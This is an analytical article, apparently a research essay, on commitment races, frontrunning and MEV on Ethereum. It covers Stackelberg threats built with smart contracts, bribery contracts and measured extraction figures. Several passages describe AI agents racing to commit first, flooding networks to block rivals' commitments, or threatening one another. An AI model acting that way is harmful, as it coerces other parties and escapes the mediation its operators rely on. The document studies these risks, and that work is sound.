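| | B stays flexible | B locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
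| **A locks in 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If a ledger puts the demands in order and the second agent sees the first demand before acting, the first agent gets 70 and the second gets 30. If both agents commit without seeing each other's demands, their demands add up to 140 and both get nothing.

An agent that can't see the other's choice has to guess. Let p be the chance that B has locked in. Agent A expects 70(1 − p) from locking in and 50(1 − p) + 30p from staying flexible, so locking in is better if p is below 40%. If each agent locks in 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy. Each then expects 42, and there is a 16% chance that both lock in and lose the whole 100.

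The ledger prevents that loss, but it also gives the agents a reason to compete for first place. The first agent gets 40 more than the second, so if the ledger's operator sells first place to the higher bidder, each agent will pay up to 40 for it. The winner keeps 70 − 40 = 30, the same as the loser, much as in Fudenberg and Tirole's duopoly. The total is still 100, but the operator now has 40 of it and the agents have 60 between them, compared with an expected 84 when they acted blindly. Both agents would therefore have preferred to act without the ledger.

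Recording demands on a ledger does not guarantee that one agent sees the other's in time, because both agents can sign before knowing about the other's demand, and both demands can enter the same block. But the chain still executes the transactions in sequence, and the second can read the result of the first. An agent can therefore write a conditional transaction that demands 70 if no demand is on record and otherwise accepts 30. If both agents do this, their demands cannot conflict. Leaving out the condition makes sense only for an agent that can convince the other beforehand that it has done so, and then the agents are again racing to commit, at an earlier stage.

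A ledger also helps little with commitments that agents make elsewhere. A public record does not protect an AI system that privately changes its own code, or settles on a policy before it has heard of its rival, without consulting that record.

A collision does far less harm in arbitrage than in the division game. If two bots send transactions for the same price gap without seeing each other's, one gets the profit and the other's transaction fails. In the Free Coin auction of November 2018, that failure cost the loser less than 1% of the prize. Suppose a prize is worth 100, a failed attempt costs 1, and a successful one costs nothing extra. A bot that expects to lose 98 times out of 100 still makes a small average profit by trying. In the division game, by contrast, an agent should stop locking in blindly once the chance of a collision passes 40%.

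### Where the comparison holds

Both kinds of race reward going first, and both pressure agents to act with less information. A bot with a slow connection could do better by raising its bids on a fixed schedule than by waiting to see its rival's bids. An agent in a commitment race has a similar reason not to wait, because by the time it learns more, it may have to accept the other side's terms.

Both kinds of race can also leave all the competitors worse off than if they had held back. However, when bots bid away their profits, much of the money goes to a miner or validator. In Kokotajlo's imagined war between two AI systems, there may be no one who benefits. The value of an arbitrage also limits what a bot has reason to spend on it, though the November 2018 bidders went somewhat past that limit once they were trapped in the auction. By contrast, two agents that carry out threats against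 each other may lose far more than the value of what they were arguing over.

A frontrunning race differs from a commitment race mainly in that an ordinary arbitrage bot doesn't threaten anyone. It doesn't need its rival's consent, and its completed trade doesn't restrict what it does next. An outside party, the block's builder or the sequencer, also decides who was first. Schelling's bargainers had no such party, and two AI systems might not have one either.

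Ordinary trading does contain some small commitments, such as a trader's limit on the price it will accept. This limit works like the bet that Schelling's buyer made, because the trader cannot accept a worse price once the transaction is running. But a loose limit lets a sandwich attacker see exactly how much there is to take, and a tight one may cause the trade to fail when the price moves for reasons unrelated to an attack.

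High opening bids are another example. On the old Ethereum network, a bidder could raise a bid but not lower it, so a rival could rely on the bid staying at least that high. The grim-trigger bidding that Daian and colleagues modelled comes closest to a real threat, though the evidence that bots used it is weak.

### How a contract makes its owner the leader

Smart contracts make much stronger threats possible. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one player may keep a coin or hand it over, and the other then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. A threat to do so over a coin is not credible, because the player making it would die too, so the first player keeps the coin. But if the second player can first set up a contract that triggers annihilation automatically unless the coin arrives, the first player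 would die by keeping the coin and so hands it over.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, turned this idea into a general model. They represent a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a "cut" that removes some of its owner's later moves. The other players can see which moves are gone. To find the owner's best contract, they add a new first move with a branch for every possible cut, then work backwards from the end of the game to compare the outcomes.

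With one contract, the model gives the same result as a Stackelberg game, economists' model of a dominant firm that commits to a plan before its competitor responds. With two contracts, the first can depend on what the second contains, so the first contract's owner can announce in advance how it will respond to every commitment the other player might make, and can punish the unwelcome ones.

Landis and Schwartzbach illustrated this with Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack. But suppose an enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the prime minister writes such a letter, and is certain to learn what the letter contains. The enemy gains an advantage by committing to punish the prime minister's commitment, because ordering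 retaliation now brings on the attack and ruling it out leaves the country undefended.

Programs are well suited to commitment because other programs can read them. No program can decide in general whether two others will behave identically, but Landis and Schwartzbach pointed out that a contract making demands about another can avoid this problem by requiring the other player to deploy one exact piece of code.

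Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observed that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. This is true in their model, where each player knows what earlier players have done. It fails in the division game if the agents can't see each other's moves, because an agent that locks in 70 can then end up with nothing.

They also found that the best contract can be very hard to work out. When only two players have contracts and everyone can see every move, the time required is proportional to the size of the game tree multiplied by the number of possible endings. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems. A player in a large game might therefore have to choose between being first and knowing what to commit to, a choice that worried Kokotajlo. But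 a contract can be effective without being the best possible one, and some of the threats that researchers have designed take only a few lines of code.

### Threats against auctions and exchanges

One such design attacks the auction for space in a block. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, considered three bidders competing for two places. Suppose a place is worth 5 to the first bidder, 8 to the second and 12 to the third, and all three know these values. In an ordinary auction, the second and third bidders each pay just over 5, enough to outbid the first.

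Now suppose the bidder with a value of 12 first deploys a contract that commits it to bid almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and just over 5, as usual, if they don't. If they agree, the leader is sure of one place, each of the others has an even chance of the second, and the winners pay almost nothing. The bidder with a value of 8 agrees because it expects to gain 4 from this lottery, compared with 3 from the auction. The bidder with a value of 5 also agrees, because it would gain nothing from the auction.

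If the bidder with a value of 5 commits first, it needs a harsher threat, such as bidding just over 8 unless the others accept the lottery. Carrying out that threat would cost it 3 more than the place is worth to it, so the others would not believe the threat without a contract. With the contract, they would gain 0 and 4 by refusing the lottery, and 4 and 6 by accepting it.

| | Ordinary auction | Bidder valuing a place at 12 commits first | Bidder valuing a place at 5 commits first |
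|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of bidder with value 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gain of bidder with value 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain of bidder with value 12 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Seller's revenue | 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The bidders collude here without having to trust each other, mainly at the seller's expense. But their payoffs depend on who commits first. The bidder with a value of 12 gets 12 if it commits first and only 6 if the lowest bidder does, which is less than it would have made in the ordinary auction. This game could give rise to a commitment race, but Landis and Schwartzbach assume an order for the contracts and do not model how bidders would compete to go first.

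The attack works best when the bidders' values are fairly close, because a bidder with an exceptionally high value would rather pay than enter a lottery. The leader can solve this by promising such bidders a place. For uniformly distributed values, Landis and Schwartzbach proved that the attack almost always works in large auctions if bidders outnumber places by less than 53%. Ethereum's current fee system, with its base fee and priority fee, is vulnerable in the same model.

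In a later paper, *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024), a block producer uses similar threats to take the whole value of a user's trade. Landis and Schwartzbach compare block producers to popsicle sellers spaced along a boardwalk. The customer can walk on to a cheaper seller but loses something by waiting. If a popsicle is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next stand, the first seller can charge at most about 0.1, since the next seller might give one away.

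The first seller can charge the full 1 by using a contract that commits them to giving popsicles away if any later seller commits to a price below 1. Undercutting is then pointless, so all the sellers charge 1. However, the later sellers earn nothing whether or not they comply, so they have no positive reason to cooperate. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first seller could share a little of the profit with them, but this becomes expensive if there are many sellers.

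### Threats against the people who run the chain

Proposers can also use threats to capture MEV. On Ethereum, validators vote on each new block, and they receive part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas et al., 2024) shows how a proposer could exploit this by announcing in advance that it will include only votes against the previous block. If enough validators comply, that block drops out of the chain and the proposer can take its MEV.

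A single validator with the minimum stake could attempt this. Sarenche and colleagues estimated that removing one block would bring in about 0.07 ETH, or €170 at October 2024 prices, raising the proposer's reward for a block by 56%. The basic version has a weakness, because voters who expect the attack to fail lose nothing extra by refusing together. An attacker that controls several proposers can create stronger incentives. Sarenche and colleagues assumed that the attacker commits first and left the order of commitments to future work. As a remedy, they proposed that the next group of voters, instead of a single proposer, decide which votes arrived on time.

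People who do not order the transactions can also make threats. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) models a contract called the Grim Forker, for people who deposit money in an exchange's trading pools. If the exchange raises its own fee above a set level, the contract moves their deposits to a copy of the exchange that charges no such fee. The threat is meant to deter the increase.

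These studies analyse models and do not report any use of the attacks on a live chain. Hajjar describes smart-contract commitments as having a history of theoretical attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach think their attack on exchanges is not feasible today, partly because the instructions available to contracts on most blockchains are too limited. They published it as a warning about what more capable systems might allow.

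Bribery is closer to practical use. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built and released working contracts that pay validators to deviate from Ethereum's rules. Each contract holds the bribe and pays it automatically when the validator proves it has done what was asked, so neither side has to trust the other. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculated that an attacker could fork the chain, replacing a recent block with its own version, by offering profit-seeking validators less than 0.09 ETH. The contracts rely on a binding promise rather than a threat, and the researchers foresee their routine use in the future. But the contracts show that at least some of the necessary tools already exist.

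### Can agents outrun a commitment device?

Xinyuan Sun, a researcher at Flashbots, makes a broader comparison between MEV and AI in *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, an undated slide presentation. Sun argues that every commitment device has a speed limit. A device has to enforce commitments and also let everyone know that it will enforce them. On a blockchain this takes at least one block, because the network has to collect the transactions, work out their results and broadcast them. Agents that act faster than this can play a whole game before the device responds.

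Suppose one user wants to buy a token and another wants to sell it. They could trade with each other and trade only the difference with an automated market maker. But they can't arrange this within one block, so each trades separately with the market maker, and bots profit from the price movements. Sun defines MEV as the value that such fast games destroy or transfer to the wrong people.

The operator of the device is also a player in the fast game. In another of Sun's examples, two people earn 1 each if they fail to cooperate. Either of them can produce 3 jointly with the operator, and all three together can produce 4. If the three divide the 4 so that no pair could do better by leaving, the first person cannot get more than 1, because the second person and the operator could make 3 on their own. The same limit applies to the second person. The operator therefore takes the remaining 2, which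 is the entire gain from cooperation, and the other two each get the 1 they would have earned without the device. The sale of first place in the division of 100 left the agents even worse off.

Sun argues from the speed limit that intelligent agents will always find games too fast for the device, that many of these games will have bad outcomes, and that these will affect the slower games too. Sun concludes that some misalignment will always remain, which is plausible if agents keep getting faster and the device does not. But one slide contains the stronger claim that fast games are "almost always" misaligned, which does not follow from the premise that many are.

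Agents can do well without a commitment device. Two bots that pursue unrelated price gaps don't need to coordinate. Agents that meet repeatedly may learn to restrain themselves, and Daian and colleagues thought some bots were doing so within a single block. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, even rivals with no way to commit can both wait for the better outcome if the gain from preemption is small. So whether a fast game goes badly depends on both its speed and what the players could gain by acting against each other. Defining MEV as value lost in fast games hides this, because the usual definition also includes profits from useful arbitrage.

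Commitment devices have problems besides speed. Sun's argument assumes that people largely know how to align games that are slow enough for the device to handle. The Stackelberg attacks cast doubt on this. The leader can take so much in those attacks because the contracts have enough time and do exactly what their owners programmed, so a faster blockchain would not help the followers.

It might reduce the losses from ordinary trading, since searchers' priority fees fell when Base switched to shorter auctions. But Anchuri and colleagues did not attribute that fall to users becoming better at coordinating.

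Sun also claims that MEV games are exactly the same as the problem of AI alignment. The slides define alignment as choosing desired outcomes, so any game that turns out badly is a failure of alignment. Researchers more often use the word to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A successful arbitrage bot usually does what its owner wants, and the trouble comes from conflicts between owners. An AI system with the wrong goals, by contrast, could do harm even without other agents to compete with. The comparison better fits the narrower problem of how AI systems with different goals can coordinate.

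### Commitments between AI agents

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) study this narrower problem in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI agents can achieve results that benefit all of them, and often assume that the agents can make credible commitments through a trusted mediator. Sun and colleagues argue that MEV shows how this assumption can fail. A block producer is also a mediator, and it sees what users have committed to, can simulate the results, and can then insert its own transaction. It has the same advantage as an auctioneer who reads the sealed bids and adds a fake one to push up the price.

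They illustrate the danger with two drivers who rely on a traffic signal. If both obey random signals, each expects a payoff of about 4.3. A driver gets 7 when the signal tells it to go fast and the other to stop, so it would gain about 2.7 by bribing whoever controls the signal. The other driver could not tell from a single signal that it was rigged. The driver who pays the bribe does not have to break any commitment, because it still obeys the signal.

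Sun and colleagues expect deployed AI agents to compete to be the Stackelberg leader. For example, an agent might flood the communication network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. Simulations provide some evidence that learning agents can exploit the leader's position. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperation and left the others just enough to accept.

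Real commitment devices have failed as well. Many rely on penalties for breaking a promise, which work only if the penalty exceeds what the promise-breaker can gain. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss in an April 2023 incident involving MEV-Boost, the software through which most Ethereum validators outsource block building. They reported no experiments, and called for researchers to test AI agents on working commitment devices, where other participants can make real money by attacking them.

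## How much of the contested value is destroyed?

Most of the measured value that bots have competed for on Ethereum has been transferred rather than destroyed. In the year to August 2025, searchers paid about 60% of their recorded revenue to block producers. The remaining 40% had to cover servers, staff and failed attempts as well as profit, so it is a rough upper limit on what searchers could afford to use up in competing. The harm to everyone else, such as crowded blocks and weaker security, is much harder to add up.

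### Transfers and waste

A fee is a transfer. If a bot pays a validator 1 ETH, the validator gains what the bot loses. Even the base fee, which Ethereum destroys, is a kind of transfer, because a smaller supply of ETH makes everyone else's holdings slightly more valuable. The waste consists of resources the race uses up that could have been used for something else.

In the Free Coin auction of November 2018, the two bots' fees went to the miner, but the auction also wasted resources. The loser's failed transaction used more gas than a simple payment, and every computer checking the chain had to run it for nothing. Both bots' owners had also paid for servers and programming, although one bot could have made the trade alone.

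| Cost | Who bears it | Transfer or waste? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees to miners or validators | Searchers | Transfer |
| Base fee that the protocol destroys | Searchers | Transfer to other holders of ETH |
| Worse price in a sandwich attack | The user under attack | Transfer to the attacker |
| Higher fees for bystanders | Other users | Transfer to miners or validators |
| Failed or pointless computation | Everyone who runs the network | Waste |
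| Duplicate servers and programming | Searchers | Waste |
| Transactions that users delay or abandon | Other users | Waste |
| Weaker security | Everyone who relies on the chain | Waste |

Congestion both transfers value and destroys it. Torres, Camino and State (2021) pointed out in *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* that attackers who bid against each other push up the price of gas for everyone, so other users must pay more or wait. The extra payments are a transfer, but the delays are a loss to those users that benefits nobody.

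Suppose a block has room for one more transaction, and a user would gain 2 from getting theirs in. A bot pays 3 for the space and uses it to take 30 from somebody else. The 3 and the 30 only change hands, but the user's 2 is lost if the user gives up. Capponi, Jia and Wang (2025) study this misuse of block space in *Maximal extractable value and allocative inefficiencies in public blockchains*. An early version of their work, *The Evolution of Blockchain* (Capponi, Jia and Wang, 2022), concluded that total welfare would be highest if all miners accepted transactions through channels hidden from frontrunners, because users would then get all the space in the block. The argument assumes that the frontrunner's transaction has no value to society, which is reasonable for a sandwich attack but not for an arbitrage that corrects a price.

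The clearest waste comes from attacks that deliberately fill blocks. Some lottery contracts pay whoever bought the last ticket before a deadline, so an attacker can buy a ticket and then crowd out all other buyers with pointless computation. Torres and colleagues found 50 such attacks, which filled an average of about 30 blocks each. Thirty-seven failed, mostly because an ordinary player still bought a ticket. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that on newer chains with very low fees, bots' speculative transactions sometimes use more than half of the gas in blocks.

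### Who pays for sandwich attacks and arbitrage?

The user bears most of the loss from a sandwich attack, but the attacker's profit doesn't measure that loss precisely. In the earlier example, a pool held 100 ETH and 600 tokens, and a user bought tokens with 50 ETH. Suppose that the token still trades at a sixth of an ETH elsewhere, and that an arbitrageur afterwards sells tokens to the pool until its price returns to that level. The table values everyone's gains and losses in ETH at the outside price.

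| | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| User | −16.7 | −33.3 |
| Sandwich bot | 0 | +30.0 |
| Arbitrageur | +16.7 | +3.3 |

The attack costs the user an extra 16.7 ETH, but the bot makes 30. The other 13.3 ETH comes at the expense of the arbitrageur, who would have profited from the user's large trade without the attack. Attackers' profits can therefore overstate the harm to users. They can also understate it, because they leave out the trading fees that the pool collects and the cost to users whose trades fail because they set tight price limits.

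The arbitrageur's profit is also someone else's loss. *SoK* (2025), a survey of proposals for separating builders and proposers within Ethereum's protocol, notes that the protocol does not create MEV, so all of it comes from users and from liquidity providers, the people who deposit money in trading pools. Suppose the outside price of the token rises to 0.24 ETH while the pool still holds 100 ETH and 600 tokens. An arbitrageur can pay in 20 ETH and take out 100 tokens worth 24 ETH, gaining 4 ETH at the liquidity providers' expense.

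But the pool's price is now correct, and an automated market maker cannot update its price unless someone trades. In their study of informed traders, Capponi and colleagues found that flows of high-fee trades permanently moved prices by about 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for low-fee trades. A lasting effect suggests that the trades brought new information into the price, so some of the traders who paid the most to go first were usefully helping to correct prices.

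This does not make the whole race useful. If one bot is ready to correct a price in the next block, a second bot with its own servers adds very little. High fees can also prevent corrections, since nobody will pay 6 to close a price gap worth 5. Bodisz, Hautsch and Voigt found that transaction fees consumed almost all the profit from arbitrage between decentralised exchanges, while large price differences persisted. Lehar and Parlour (2023) likewise conclude in *Battle of the Bots* that arbitrage may be socially beneficial or wasteful.

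### How much should contestants spend?

In economics, rent dissipation is the share of a prize that contestants together spend competing for it. Two standard models predict how large that share will be.

In a Tullock contest, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a player that spends x when everyone together spends X expects to gain

V × x/X − x

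The player should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit of expected prize, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If all n players are identical, X = nx, so each spends V(n − 1)/n² and total spending is V(n − 1)/n.

In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the highest bidder always wins. If all the players know that the prize is worth V to each of them, none can safely settle on one bid, because a rival could bid slightly more. So they bid at random, and their total spending averages V. With two players, each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and V, so on average the winner pays two thirds of V and the loser pays one third.

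For a prize of 100, the models give these figures:

| Players | Tullock: each spends | Tullock: total | All-pay: each spends on average | All-pay: average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 5 | 100 |

In a Tullock contest, total spending rises with the number of players, although each player spends less. In an all-pay auction, just two rivals spend the full value of the prize between them, on average. A speed race affected by random network delays resembles a Tullock contest, because spending more improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. Fee bidding is closer to an all-pay auction, although the losers of the 2018 bidding wars paid only part of their bids.

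Neither formula shows how much of the spending is wasted. If five searchers spend 80 on fees, the money goes to validators, but if they spend it on faster servers that have no other use, it is wasted. Daian and colleagues observed that high-frequency trading firms in conventional markets have built private networks that cost billions of dollars.

Actual spending can be well below these predictions. A bot with no rival needs to pay only the minimum fee, and Daian and colleagues saw many opportunities that only one bot bid on. Bots also bid less when they are unsure whether they have a rival.

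Unequal ability has a similar effect. Suppose a slow bot can get only 50 from an opportunity worth 100 to a fast one. The slow bot will never bid more than 50, so the fast one doesn't need to either. In the all-pay model, the fast bot spends 25 on average and the slow one 12.5, for a total of 37.5 instead of 100. The fast bot keeps an average of 50 after its costs.

Bidders may also value a prize differently without knowing one another's values. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the values are independent, total spending in an all-pay auction equals, on average, only the second-highest value. But searchers' values tend to rise and fall together because they all see the same price gaps. In a simulation with five bidders and moderately correlated values, the all-pay auction raised 41% less than a sealed-bid auction in which only the winner paid. Bots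 that meet repeatedly may also learn to bid less, as some possibly did in 2018.

Neither formula depends on who receives the money. A bot that expects to make 100 has the same reason to outbid its rivals whether its fee goes to a miner, a validator or a public fund. Even a refund might change little, since a winner that got half its fee back could bid twice as much. Redirecting the money can compensate users, and moving the competition from servers to fees can replace wasted spending with a transfer, but neither change makes it less valuable to be first.

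The recipient may also have a reason to keep the race going. Capponi, Jia and Wang found that validators were reluctant to give up their income from frontrunning, which limited the use of private channels that could have protected users.

### What researchers have measured on Ethereum

The first large counts measured traders' profits, not waste. Torres and colleagues searched Ethereum's first 11.3 million blocks, up to November 2020, and found 199,725 frontrunning attacks with a total profit of $18.41 million. Nearly all were sandwich attacks, which made about $12.8 million based on their reported average profit. The count covers four exchanges and leaves out ordinary arbitrage and liquidations. It is a lower bound because the researchers chose strict rules that would miss some attacks rather than accuse innocent traders.

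The attackers apparently kept most of this money. Torres and colleagues put miners' income from sandwich attackers' fees at more than $300,000, but the average cost they report, $19.41 per attack, implies a total of about $3.8 million. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the higher one is right and the attackers spent all of it on fees, they gave up only about 23% of what they took.

Qin and colleagues found far more by including arbitrage and liquidations and by covering the trading boom of early 2021. Between December 2018 and August 2021, they counted $540.54 million in profit:

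- $277.02 million from 1,151,448 arbitrages
- $174.34 million from 750,529 sandwich attacks
- $89.18 million from 31,057 liquidations

They included arbitrage only if all the trades were in one transaction, and sandwich attacks only if all three trades were in the same block. Some of the apparent attacks may also have been coincidences.

The most detailed recent figures come from libmev, a dataset covering September 2024 to August 2025. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide $168.5 million of extracted value into the tips that searchers paid and the profit they kept. In the table, a backrun is an arbitrage immediately after a particular user's trade, while other arbitrage does not target a particular trade. The fourth column divides total tips by total value.

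| Type | Value extracted | Tips paid | Tips as share of value | Average share per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | $66.5 million | $57.8 million | 87% | 95% |
| Other arbitrage | $52.6 million | $18.3 million | 35% | 67% |
| Backruns | $28.2 million | $18.3 million | 65% | 76% |
| Liquidations | $21.2 million | $7.0 million | 33% | 68% |
| All | $168.5 million | $101.3 million | 60% | 79% |

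The last two columns differ because most of the money comes from a few very large prizes. The median transaction extracted about $3, while the top 1% of transactions accounted for 68% of the value. A winner that pays 95% of a $3 prize and 30% of a $1 million prize pays an average share of 62.5% but keeps about 70% of the money. The 79% average therefore overstates the share of the total value that searchers gave up.

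Searchers kept $67.2 million in total. As a group, they would have lost money on these trades if they had spent more than that on servers, staff and failed attempts. If competition had driven their net profit to zero, private waste would have been about 40% of the extracted value. It would have been much less if their costs were low, but the dataset does not record those costs.

Sandwich attackers kept only 13% of their takings, which suggests that competition had become much fiercer since the period Torres and colleagues studied. But that competition mainly benefited block producers, and users still lost money. The $66.5 million is the best figure here for users' losses, although it includes some profit that arbitrageurs would otherwise have made.

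The true total is probably higher. *Open vs. Sealed* describes the data as covering extraction across three order-flow providers, services that pass on users' transactions. The data include 890,967 sandwich attacks, or about one for every three blocks over the year. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) found an average of more than one per block. The two studies may differ in dates and definitions, but the gap is large.

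Mizrach and Yoshida also estimate that traders would together pay nearly $7.2 million a month to guarantee a place in the first quarter of the block. This indicates how much a good position is worth to them, not how much they lost.

The usual detection methods also miss arbitrage between a blockchain and a conventional exchange such as Binance, because half of each trade takes place off the chain. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib (2024) studied these trades separately in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance* because the standard categories do not include them. The libmev categories leave them out too, so $168.5 million is not a complete figure for MEV on Ethereum. In *SoK*, a history of MEV research, Mancino and Sevim (2026) call for standard measures and shared tests of detection methods.

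It is also unclear how builders and validators divided the $101.3 million. The two studies of the libmev data differ on whether the tips go to builders or to proposers. Searchers usually pay the builder, who then bids for the proposer's block. Adadurov and colleagues cite a finding that the profit margins of the three leading builders ranged from slightly below zero to just over 5% of the block's value, which would mean that proposers receive most of what reaches the builders. Mizrach and Yoshida estimate that gas fees from sandwich attacks fund nearly 15% of MEV payments to validators.

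Builders keep a larger share of profits when they have private information. In *Information and Market Power in DeFi Intermediation* (Azar, Casillas and Farboodi, 2024), a 1% increase in the value of that information raised their share by 0.57%. This advantage also concentrates power over transaction ordering. Two builders now produce nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks, according to Mizrach and Yoshida.

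### When rewriting the chain pays

Lost security is the hardest loss to measure. Miners and validators earn a reward for each block they add, which normally makes extending the chain more profitable than replacing part of it. But if a recent block contains a very valuable opportunity, a miner could make more by producing a rival version of that block and taking the profit itself.

Daian and colleagues identified a block in which one arbitrage earned 101.6 ETH because of an error in an exchange's pricing formula. The miner's standard reward was 3 ETH, and ordinary fees added 0.022 ETH. A new block like this one could be the target of an undercutting attack, in which a miner replaces the block and leaves some of the money for other miners so that they have a reason to build on the replacement.

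A time-bandit attack rewrites blocks from further back and exploits what the attacker has learned since. Daian and colleagues gave the example of a token whose price rises from $1 to $3 in a day, after $1 million of trading at the old price. An attacker who rewrites that day's blocks to become the buyer in every trade gains $2 million before costs. In March 2019, renting enough computing power to outpace Ethereum's other miners for 24 hours would have cost an estimated $1.78 million, leaving a profit of about $220,000. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the token would still sell for $3 after somebody had rewritten a day of trading.

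An attacker with a minority of the network's computing power may find forking the chain worth the risk if the prize is large enough. Qin and colleagues calculated that a miner with 10% of the power would gain by forking if the available MEV was more than four times the block reward. They found at least 2,407 blocks above that level between December 2018 and August 2021. The largest contained 8,453.9 ETH of MEV, worth $4.1 million and 616.6 times the reward and fees. In their model, that was enough to make forking worthwhile for a miner with only 0.1% of the power.

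These figures measure the incentive to attack, not actual attacks. There appears to be no publicly confirmed time-bandit attack on Ethereum's main network or any other large chain. Attackers have rewritten smaller chains, including Ethereum Classic, but they did so to spend the same coins twice. A very short rewrite to capture MEV might go unnoticed, because it could look like the accidental discarding of a block that sometimes happens when two appear at almost the same time. Daian and colleagues found no sign that miners were colluding with arbitrage bots, although both could have profited. Miners may have feared that an open attack would reduce the value of the currency they earned.

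The original attack no longer works on Ethereum in the same form, because an attacker cannot rent computing power to outpace validators. Validators also normally finalise blocks after about 13 minutes, and attackers would lose at least a third of all the ETH that validators have deposited if they reversed a finalised block. The most recent blocks have less protection, and the voting attack that Sarenche and colleagues analysed targets them.

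## Why do bots send transactions before they know there is a profit to take?

On newer chains with very low fees, a bot often can't see an opportunity until a rival has taken it, and a failed attempt can cost less than a cent. Many bots therefore send a steady stream of probes, which are transactions that check for a profit while they execute and stop if there is none. Probes that find no profit account for much of the waste on these chains.

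*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, published by Flashbots in June 2025, examined one of these bots on Base. In one successful arbitrage, the bot made $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. But for each success, it sent about 350 transactions that ended without a trade. One of these read the prices in dozens of trading pools and used about 2.6 million gas. On average, the bot used about 132 million gas per success, although a simple arbitrage between two pools can take as little as 200,000.

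### When does a blind attempt pay?

Most rollups have no public mempool, and neither does Solana, a fast blockchain separate from Ethereum. This helps protect users from sandwich attacks, but it also hides the trades that create ordinary arbitrage. Suppose a user's purchase raises the price in one pool halfway through a block. Outsiders learn of the purchase only when the sequencer publishes the block, and by then another transaction in the same block may have closed the price gap. To win, a bot must get its own transaction into that block after the purchase, which means sending it before the purchase is visible.

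*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) models this as a game in which an opportunity appears at a random moment and players notice it only after a delay. The first player to act after it appears wins, but every action costs money, even if it comes too early.

Smart contracts make blind attempts practical, because a transaction can read prices and decide whether to trade as it runs. An attempt is worth making if

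chance of success × profit from a success > cost of an attempt

The bot that Flashbots examined used about 376,000 gas per attempt. According to Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, arbitrage bots on Base paid a median of 0.0047 gwei per unit of gas in early 2025. At that price, and with ETH at $2,500, an attempt would cost about 0.44 cents. With one success in 351 attempts, the bot would break even if its average success brought in

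351 × $0.0044 ≈ $1.55

The $0.12 arbitrage fell well short of this, so the bot presumably relied on occasional larger wins or paid less than usual for gas. At 1 gwei per unit of gas, the bot would need to make about $330 per success, far more than a typical arbitrage earns.

Wang and colleagues worked out how many probes bots would send if anyone could join in. Suppose a block contains S probes and one opportunity worth r, all in random order. The opportunity is equally likely to fall in any of S + 1 places: before the first probe, between two probes or after the last. A probe catches it in every case except the last, so each probe expects to earn r/(S + 1). If an attempt costs c, bots keep adding probes until r/(S + 1) = c, which gives

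S = r/c − 1

If an opportunity is worth $1 and each probe costs 1 cent, bots send 99 probes. If the cost halves, they send 199. They spend about $1 in total either way, so lower fees increase computation without increasing the bots' profit.

The model assumes identical bots and free entry, but Flashbots traced more than 80% of the probing on Base over 900,000 blocks to two operators. Operators with so few rivals might probe less than the model predicts and keep some of the profit. But most bots probably did no better than the model suggests. Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, found that speculative searching on Base and Optimism lost money on average after counting the fees for failed attempts.

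Wang and colleagues give short block times as another reason for probing, because a bot has less time to find an opportunity and respond before the next block. However, Solmaz and colleagues found much less probing on Arbitrum, which produces a block about every 250 milliseconds, than on Base and Optimism, which produce one every two seconds. They point out that prices have less time to drift apart between fast blocks. Arbitrum also had a minimum gas price of 0.01 gwei, about 20 times the median that arbitrage bots paid on Optimism. Its first-come, first-served ordering meant that a bot could not offer a low fee to get a place near the end of a block, after most of the trades that might create an opportunity. The evidence that low fees and hidden transactions cause probing is therefore stronger than the evidence that short block times do.

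### How much space do probes take up?

Estimates for the same chain range from about a quarter of its activity to more than half, mainly because researchers have counted different things at different times.

| Study | Chain and period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | Base, February 2025 | Gas used by transactions that read exchange prices at least four times and moved no tokens | 56% |
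| Solmaz and colleagues | Base, January to March 2025 | Gas used by all transactions sent to arbitrage contracts | 51% |
| Solmaz and colleagues | Arbitrum, January to March 2025 | Same | 7% |
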